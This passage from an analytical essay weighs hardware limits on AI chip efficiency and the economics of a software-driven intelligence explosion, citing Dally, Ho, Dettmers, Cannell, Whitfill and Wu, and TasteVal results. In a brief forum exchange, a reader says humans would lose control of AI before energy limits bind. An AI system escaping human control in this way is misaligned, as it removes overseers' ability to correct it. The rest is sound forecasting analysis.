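| More silicon per chip | 2 | 4,800 |

The largest gain comes from using shorter numbers. They take less memory, and the circuit that multiplies them shrinks roughly with the square of their length in bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but neural networks tolerate such rough arithmetic well.

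The second factor comes from arithmetic units built for neural networks. An older instruction performed one multiplication and one addition, using 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its data took another 30, so the chip used 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. Nvidia then added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers. One of these uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* quotes Dally as saying that GPUs can now be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" and still run any program.

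Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3, although Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. Dally's slides list five processes, so that move took four steps. Four full generations would have raised the work done at the same power about 60-fold under Dennard scaling, but only about fourfold at a fixed voltage, which is close to the actual factor of 3.

The last factor is more silicon. The B200 joins two pieces, each as large as a lithography machine can print. Dally puts the gain in operations per joule at 1,250-fold, about a quarter of the gain in speed, so the chip also uses more power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that GPU improvements have usually come with higher energy use and prices. Processors under Dennard scaling improved without these increases.

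The 5,000-fold figure is a best case. A program that needs numbers as long as before and cannot skip any zeros would gain only a factor of 75 (12.5 × 3 × 2). Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds a similar pattern. Performance with 16-bit numbers rose by 36% a year, or about 40-fold over twelve years, and special number formats and arithmetic units added further gains.

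### What engineers can repeat

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives an earlier version of the breakdown, which ends with the H100 and totals 1,000-fold (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2). Comparing the two versions shows where the latest fivefold gain came from. Shorter numbers doubled the speed, using twice as much silicon doubled it again, and better manufacturing added 20%. Doing more arithmetic per instruction, previously Nvidia's second-largest source of progress, added nothing further.

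The gains from cutting overhead and shortening numbers are nearly exhausted. Overhead now takes 30 of every 190 picojoules, so removing all of it would save less than a sixth of the energy. Engineers can halve the length of 4-bit numbers only twice before they reach a single bit.

However, AI companies have not yet realized the full gain from 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training a large language model was 1.9 times as fast with the company's 4-bit format as with 8-bit numbers, and that the format tripled peak speed when running models. DeepSeek-R1 scored within about 1% of its 8-bit results on tests of reasoning and knowledge after it was converted to 4 bits.

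Nvidia can also join more pieces of silicon, but each one adds to the price and power consumption. Better manufacturing is the most repeatable source of efficiency, and it contributed a factor of 3 in twelve years.

Much of the growth in AI computing has come from spending. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Computing per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year, so larger budgets and longer training runs would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports similar growth in spending on computing, which is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Four more years of quadrupling would bring that to about $10 trillion a year, so spending growth must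 slow down soon.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, or 100-fold per decade, and every 2.7 years after that, or 13-fold per decade. The efficiency of AI chips has grown faster than the later rate, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, or 29-fold per decade. The record for power capacity in a single data centre has grown faster than chip efficiency, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year.

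### More AI researchers or faster ones

Most of these gains let a chip do more things at once. They do less for the speed of a single AI system.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. According to calwoo's *NVIDIA GPU Hardware for Deep Learning*, memory speed is usually the limit when a chip handles a single request. Dividing memory speed by the size of the weights therefore gives a rough ceiling on how many tokens per second the model can write for that request.

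The table does this for a hypothetical model with 50 billion weights running on a single chip. The model uses 8-bit weights on the first two chips and 4-bit weights on the B200.

| Chip | Peak operations per second | Memory speed | Size of the weights | Most tokens per second for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 trillion | 2 TB/s | 50 GB | 40 |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 trillion | 3 TB/s | 50 GB | 60 |
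| B200 (2024) | 20,000 trillion | 8 TB/s | 25 GB | 320 |

Peak arithmetic speed rose 16-fold, while the maximum speed of one copy of the model rose eightfold. A factor of 2 in that eightfold gain came from halving the number of bits per weight, which engineers can do only twice more.

When the B200 runs a single copy, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The model needs about 100 billion operations per token. Without skipping zeros, the chip can do 10,000 trillion operations per second, enough for 100,000 tokens. It could run about 300 copies at 320 tokens per second each, because it can read the weights once for all of them. The real number is lower because each copy also has to read its own record of the preceding text, but running many copies still uses the chip far better than running one.

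An AI company can make a single copy of a model run faster by splitting the weights across many chips that read their shares at the same time, but this is expensive. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, points out that very large models already need so much fast memory and so many GPUs to answer one prompt that each token costs much more.

The chips also have to exchange results after each of the model's layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges alone then take half a millisecond per token, so the model cannot exceed 2,000 tokens per second however many chips it runs on. Faster connections would shorten each exchange, but distance sets a minimum time. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100, so a signal to a chip two metres away takes at least 12 cycles.

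Even 320 tokens per second is far faster than a person can talk. AIs that do research may therefore start out much faster than human researchers, and better chips would then mainly increase how many can run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity for running AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

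### An energy limit for conventional chips

In their 2023 paper on the limits of chip efficiency, Ho and colleagues estimate how many operations per joule today's kind of chip could ever perform. They consider 4-bit operations and add up two costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Symbol | Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
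|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10^−20 J | 10^−18 J |
| N | Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| C | Capacitance of a metre of wire | 2 × 10^−11 F | 2 × 10^−10 F |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for Q starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat that erasing one bit of information must release. This is kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A transistor that used so little energy would make constant errors because of random thermal motion, so Ho's team assumes that reliable switching takes at least ten times as much.

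The estimate of N starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and in a typical chip only a tenth of the transistors switch in any one cycle, which gives 30. Real chips also need control circuits, so the worst case is 100 times higher. For the wires, the best case assumes that capacitance per metre falls tenfold, although it has barely changed since 2007.

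Voltage has a large effect because the energy lost in wires is proportional to its square. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. One group of researchers found that circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, and another argued that practical chips need at least 0.5. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 would cut the energy lost in wires 49-fold, while lowering it to 0.5 would only about halve it. Much of the remaining room for improvement thus depends on lowering the voltage, which has barely fallen since 2004 because of leakage.

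The model leaves out leakage because FinFET transistors have made it small. Ho and his co-authors say this omission is safe as long as the voltage stays high enough. It is least safe at 0.1 volts, where the threshold voltage would have to be very low, so the most favourable results may be too optimistic.

The researchers drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the result for each draw. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of about 5 in either direction.

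To compare this limit with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit then becomes 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times what the H100 achieves. They gave a 50% chance that progress ends before that point. One standard deviation below or above that estimate, the limit is about 40 or about 1,000 times what the H100 achieves.

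Newer chips have used up part of this room. The table compares the same limit with later chips, using 1,000 watts for the B200's power. Its last row extends the 40% yearly trend from the efficiency Rahman gives for Meta's MTIA chip in October 2024.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Factor left |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 |
| Meta MTIA | 2.1 × 10^12 | 140 |
| B200 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 120 |
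| Trend value for October 2026 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 70 |

At 4-bit precision, however, the B200 performs about 10^13 operations per joule, still a factor of 470 below the limit. The two results differ because halving the length of numbers in theory cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, but on the B200 it only doubles the speed. Engineers have begun to get more from 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis puts the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's next chip, the B300, more than 50% above the B200's, although the B300 also draws more power.

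An experimental Nvidia chip is closer to the limit. Dally reports that it performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts when half of its inputs are zero. That leaves room for about a 50-fold improvement. The chip is most efficient at low voltage, where its clock runs at 152 megahertz, compared with 1,760 megahertz at high voltage. A data centre built from such chips could run more AI researchers on the same electricity, but it would need much more silicon, and each researcher could well be slower.

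The estimate also leaves out most of the energy computers use to move data. Ho's team gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from main memory, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips save energy by using each number many times after reading it, but a whole computer cannot come near the limit unless engineers also find a way to move data with much less energy.

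Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that the current type of chip has room for about a 100-fold improvement. This figure comes from the same work by Ho and his colleagues, so it is not independent support.

Forethought's second figure, about six orders of magnitude, is for technology that approaches Landauer's limit. At that limit, one joule is enough for 3 × 10^20 bit erasures. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the 10^13 that Forethought gives for chips in early 2025. The calculation leaves out the energy needed for reliable switching and charging wires. Reaching the limit would require a new kind of device, and past device changes have often taken decades from the first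 demonstration. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further, but researchers have demonstrated it only on a very small scale.

### Dettmers and Fu on how much is left

Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute for AI, who helped develop methods for running models with fewer bits per number, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". He thinks their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and that Nvidia has since added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, specialized arithmetic units, faster stacked memory, hardware that moves blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. His research suggests that using even fewer bits would bring only trade-offs, such as saving memory but slowing computation.

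Dettmers argues that moving data is the deeper problem. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel from memory, and the resources this takes grow quickly with distance. Nvidia could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic units, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to use them all. Dettmers expects better connections between the chips in a rack to help until 2026 or 2027. In his account, cheaper computing once offset the growing amount of computing needed for better models, but it no longer does, so AI companies already spend exponentially more for steady improvement. In December 2025 he predicted that further gains from scaling would become physically infeasible within one or two years.

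He also applies this to self-improving AI, writing that a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacturing and testing of stacked memory and would have little else in a GPU left to improve.

Dettmers is right that many of the gains were one-off, and Nvidia's own breakdown supports him, but his date of 2018 is harder to defend. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016. Some of that gain came before 2018, but computing per dollar has kept rising since 2023. Dally's figures show a 160-fold rise in peak speed from the V100 of 2017 to the B200. Shorter numbers, skipping zeros and doubling the silicon account for a factor of 16 (4 × 2 × 2). The remaining factor of 10 comes from everything else, including the extra power the newer chip uses.

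One-off gains can sustain progress for a long time if engineers keep finding new ones. Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from skipping more multiplications by zero, using better number formats and moving less data. He has a commercial interest in selling chips, but he also knows what Nvidia is working on. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a tenfold gain would take about seven years.

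Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case, state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Today's models were also trained on older chips, so they don't yet show what the newest chips can do.

Fu's figures imply that using chips more fully could bring large but limited gains. Raising utilization from 20% to 60% would triple the speed of training, and raising it from 5% to 50% would make running models ten times cheaper. But utilization can't exceed 100%, and much of the idle time occurs because the arithmetic units are waiting for data, as Dettmers describes.

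In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help write the specialised GPU programs that raise utilisation. These programs run on existing chips, so an AI could achieve this gain within months, much sooner than a gain that depends on a new manufacturing process.

### Cannell's successive barriers

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on the forum LessWrong, describes the end of Moore's law as a series of barriers, each of which stops some kinds of computer and lets a narrower group continue. The end of Dennard scaling stopped processors that run instructions one after another. He expects the end of improvements in energy efficiency to stop GPUs next, because they keep memory and arithmetic apart. Chips that compute inside their memory, more like a brain, could go further. Only reversible or quantum computers could continue past the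 last barrier.

The first barrier matches what happened after 2004, when parallel chips kept improving but serial speed did not. The second resembles Dettmers's argument about data movement, but Cannell names a type of chip that could overcome it. If he is right, AI would have to redesign chips and models together, because current models run best on GPUs.

Cannell also makes the stronger claim, in *Brain Efficiency*, that energy loss in wires is hard to avoid. Light can carry signals over long distances with little loss, but its wavelength is too large for the short connections inside a chip, and superconducting wires are even less practical. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* summarises his view as holding that the brain is already at a physical frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth.

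Physicists on the forum disputed Cannell's limit on wires. They argued that the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance and the square of the voltage, and that Landauer's limit fixes neither. Signals of 60 millivolts instead of 600 would cut the loss 100-fold. They are right that Cannell's limit does not hold for wires, and Ho's estimate uses the same formula. But a transistor has to respond to the weaker signal, and at 60 millivolts even an ideal one changes its current only tenfold, so the old problem with transistors still limits how far the voltage can be lowered.

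Another critic doubted that the brain's efficiency matters much for takeoff. A brain uses about 20 watts, so an AI that needed 1,000 times as much power would use 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, far less than a chip engineer's wage. But energy would limit how many such systems the world could run. One reader concluded from Cannell's figures that AI would stop at the equivalent of about a billion human brains until it could expand the power supply. Another reader replied that humans would have lost control long before then.

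### What a factor of 200 allows

A 200-fold gain is about 7.6 doublings, which would take about 16 years at 40% growth a year. If AI made chip research ten times faster and factories kept up, it would take less than two years.

The limit would cut off most of the growth in models of the chip technology loop. In the earlier example with three-year rounds, chips improved 77-fold in nine years and about 500,000-fold in twelve. With room for a factor of 200, chips stop improving early in the fourth round. If only Dally's factor of 10 remains, they stop improving in the third, when acceleration has barely begun.

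A factor of 200 is still large compared with the 18-fold growth in research that kept Moore's law going until 2014. With the same electricity, chips at the limit could run 200 times as many AI researchers, or developers could use the extra computing to train a more capable model. Forethought equates six orders of magnitude with about two jumps in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a factor of 200 would equal about three quarters of one jump.

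Energy efficiency does not directly limit the price of computing. Ho and his colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, computing would cost one-eleventh as much without any gain in efficiency. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore lower the cost of automated AI researchers for some time after efficiency stopped improving, but each would still need as much power as before.

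AI companies could also use more electricity. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's supply and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Together with a 200-fold gain in efficiency, that would allow about 20,000 times as much computing. Using that much electricity would require about a hundred times as many chips of the same wattage, and chip factories take years to build.

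## Whether software progress alone could make new chips unnecessary

If AI could improve itself far enough on the chips that companies already own, the time needed to develop a new transistor or build a new factory would matter much less. The slow-takeoff argument from chip history would lose its first premise, that AI progress needs better hardware.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that software progress alone could be enough. They point out that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

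### Research on existing chips

AI already does a growing part of this research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with people giving only broad oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

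Full automation would produce a workforce far larger than the thousands of people the leading companies now employ. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan's team allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing to run than today's models.

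Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating depends on r, the returns to software research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r by comparing the growth of software efficiency in three fields of AI with the number of papers published in each. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1.

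Chan and his co-authors turn these estimates into a timetable. They write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the effective number of researchers, and λ measures how much more a larger group achieves working in parallel. In this version r equals λ/β. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76). At the current pace, training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months.

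| Doubling | Length | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 7.9 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17 months |

Nine doublings would take about 17 months, compared with 40 months without any acceleration. By then, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today.

This timetable is probably too short. A λ of 1.40 means that two researchers working side by side achieve more than twice as much as one, but economists usually expect some of their work to overlap. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The third doubling is also shorter than the training run for a leading model, which can take three months or more. Companies could avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving a finished model, but nobody knows how much a model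 can be improved this way.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the self-improvement loop does not yet sustain itself. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. In their data, one point on the index corresponds to roughly 15% more software efficiency, and efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. AI can therefore sustain an acceleration in progress only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after models had gained about 16 points, or about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

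### When experiments hold back thinking

The 17-month timetable assumes that a shortage of computing never slows the research. But researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of chips stays the same, the pace of research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily thinking can replace computing. If the price of thinking falls by 1% relative to the price of computing, σ is the percentage by which companies increase their ratio of thinking to computing. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking soon adds little because researchers lack the computing to test their new ideas.

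A standard formula for research output F, with computing K and thinking L equally important at the start, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, F is the square root of K × L. The table shows how many times faster research becomes as thinking increases and computing stays fixed.

| Amount of thinking | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
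| 100× | 30× | 10× | 6× | 1.98× |
| 10,000× | 2,550× | 100× | 15× | 2× |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 32× | 2× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, millions of AI researchers would only double the speed of research. But the limit can be higher even when inputs are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the equivalent of 0.83 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year of progress would take 12 days. Progress could not accelerate further, but this would already be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense.

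Even at an elasticity of 1, a fixed supply of computing can stop the acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimate from company spending that computing accounts for about two thirds of the inputs to AI research and people for one third. A hundredfold increase in thinking then raises research output only 4.6-fold (100^(1/3)), and r falls to a third of its previous value, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. Another of their methods, which uses OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing instead of published papers, gives an r of about 0.96 even before this reduction.

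The reduction assumes that an experiment always needs the same amount of computing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* objects that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If the computing needed for each experiment fell as quickly as the computing needed to run each AI researcher, a company could run more of both on the same chips, and r would keep its original value.

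### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu examined how the mix of computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 yearly observations in total from between 2014 and 2024.

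The share of companies' spending that went to wages fell. If computing and staff were complements, that share would have risen, because companies would have spent more on staff to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. The fall gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so computing and staff look like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They supposed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Their estimate of the elasticity was then −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

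The answers differ because the price of an experiment falls under one definition and rises under the other. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but one that grows in proportion to the largest run costs ten times as much. Under the first definition, companies shifted their spending towards experiments as they became cheaper, while under the second they spent more on experiments even though these had become more expensive, presumably because they could not do without them.

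Neither estimate is strong evidence. Another way of calculating computing prices lowers the 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to it to tell which side the true value is on. The estimate for large experiments stays near or below zero in every check, but Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The ratio itself is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%.

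Whether software progress could make new chips unnecessary depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, more efficient software does not help, because it reduces the compute needed for both by the same factor and companies use the savings to train larger models. A company could avoid this by keeping its largest model the same size for a while, or by learning to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs. An AI that did this better than people would get more useful experiments out of the same chips.

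Computing would not stay fixed in practice either. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham's team cites, so it would grow 5.4-fold during the 17 months of Chan's timetable. That would raise the limit in the table's last column from 2 to about 11. The added chips would be known types from existing factories, so this growth does not depend on a new transistor. But if companies enlarged their biggest training runs by the same factor, they could run no more full-scale experiments than before.

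*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates software returns using a model that explicitly excludes shortages of computing for experiments and training.

### How much computing better researchers save

An AI that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs in every attempt. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

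Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. If computing per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate, chip makers would need about two years to provide the same 2.3-fold gain.

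The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. More thinking also seems to make the same model more efficient. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier version, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more, and the margin of error includes no gain. These results support the view that thinking can replace some computing.

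Jaffe and Sherburn's tests do not settle the dispute over large experiments, because every test ran on a single chip. An AI could be excellent at choosing small experiments and still need a huge training run to find out whether an idea works at full scale. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the saving as time on one chip, and did not test whether a company with thousands of chips could do the same work with fewer.

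Progress on these problems was also easier to measure than in much real research, because the AI could check its work against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. The human experts could see their scores, so this comparison is unfair to the AI, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

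Final results improved much more slowly than efficiency. Recent models reach a good result much sooner than earlier ones, but performance measured by the best result within 40 hours doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts did not produce one either, so the test provides little evidence about who would make the next big discovery.

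If the trend carries over to the leading companies, it strengthens the software loop considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn added the trend to the model by Cunningham and his co-authors and found that software progress would sustain itself for most plausible values if AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

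### Software gains that run out

Dennard scaling ended because voltages stopped falling, even though transistors kept shrinking. Software progress could break down in a similar way if it depends on something that stops growing, and at least one major advance depends on larger training runs.

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that replaced an older type, called LSTMs, after 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much computing each type needs to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a modest level of accuracy, 29 times as much at a higher level, and about 77 times as much at the amount of computing used in 2017. The transformer's advantage therefore grew as companies trained larger models, but a better method of adjusting a model's weights during training helped about equally at every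 size.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show how a fixed amount of computing could limit the gains from better algorithms. If capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. The gains from real algorithms are less sharply limited, and some do not depend on the scale of training at all.

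This is a problem for the estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains they attribute to software may have needed that growth, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Similarly, returns to clock speed looked excellent until 2004 because they were measured while voltages could still fall. But other omissions could make the true r higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements to a model after its main training run.

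In a test by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, one source of gains stopped while another continued. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may get further before levelling off.

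Some software gains, such as those from using more of a chip's capacity, also have a fixed limit. Cunningham's team expects such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the system it is good at and progress then slows until AI can improve the rest.

The comparison with Dennard scaling is weaker as a guide to what happens next. The 60-millivolt limit comes from physics, and nobody has found a similar law for learning algorithms. A new algorithm also doesn't require a new factory. Researchers may have found methods that work best in large training runs because they expected computing to keep growing. An AI confined to existing chips could look for methods that make better use of small runs.

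Software progress has not generally broken down so far. But the computing used to train leading language models has grown rapidly the whole time, so no one has been able to observe how software progresses without that growth. If AI companies need larger training runs to benefit from many future improvements, as they did with the transformer, they will need more computing, and the software loop will still depend on new chips.
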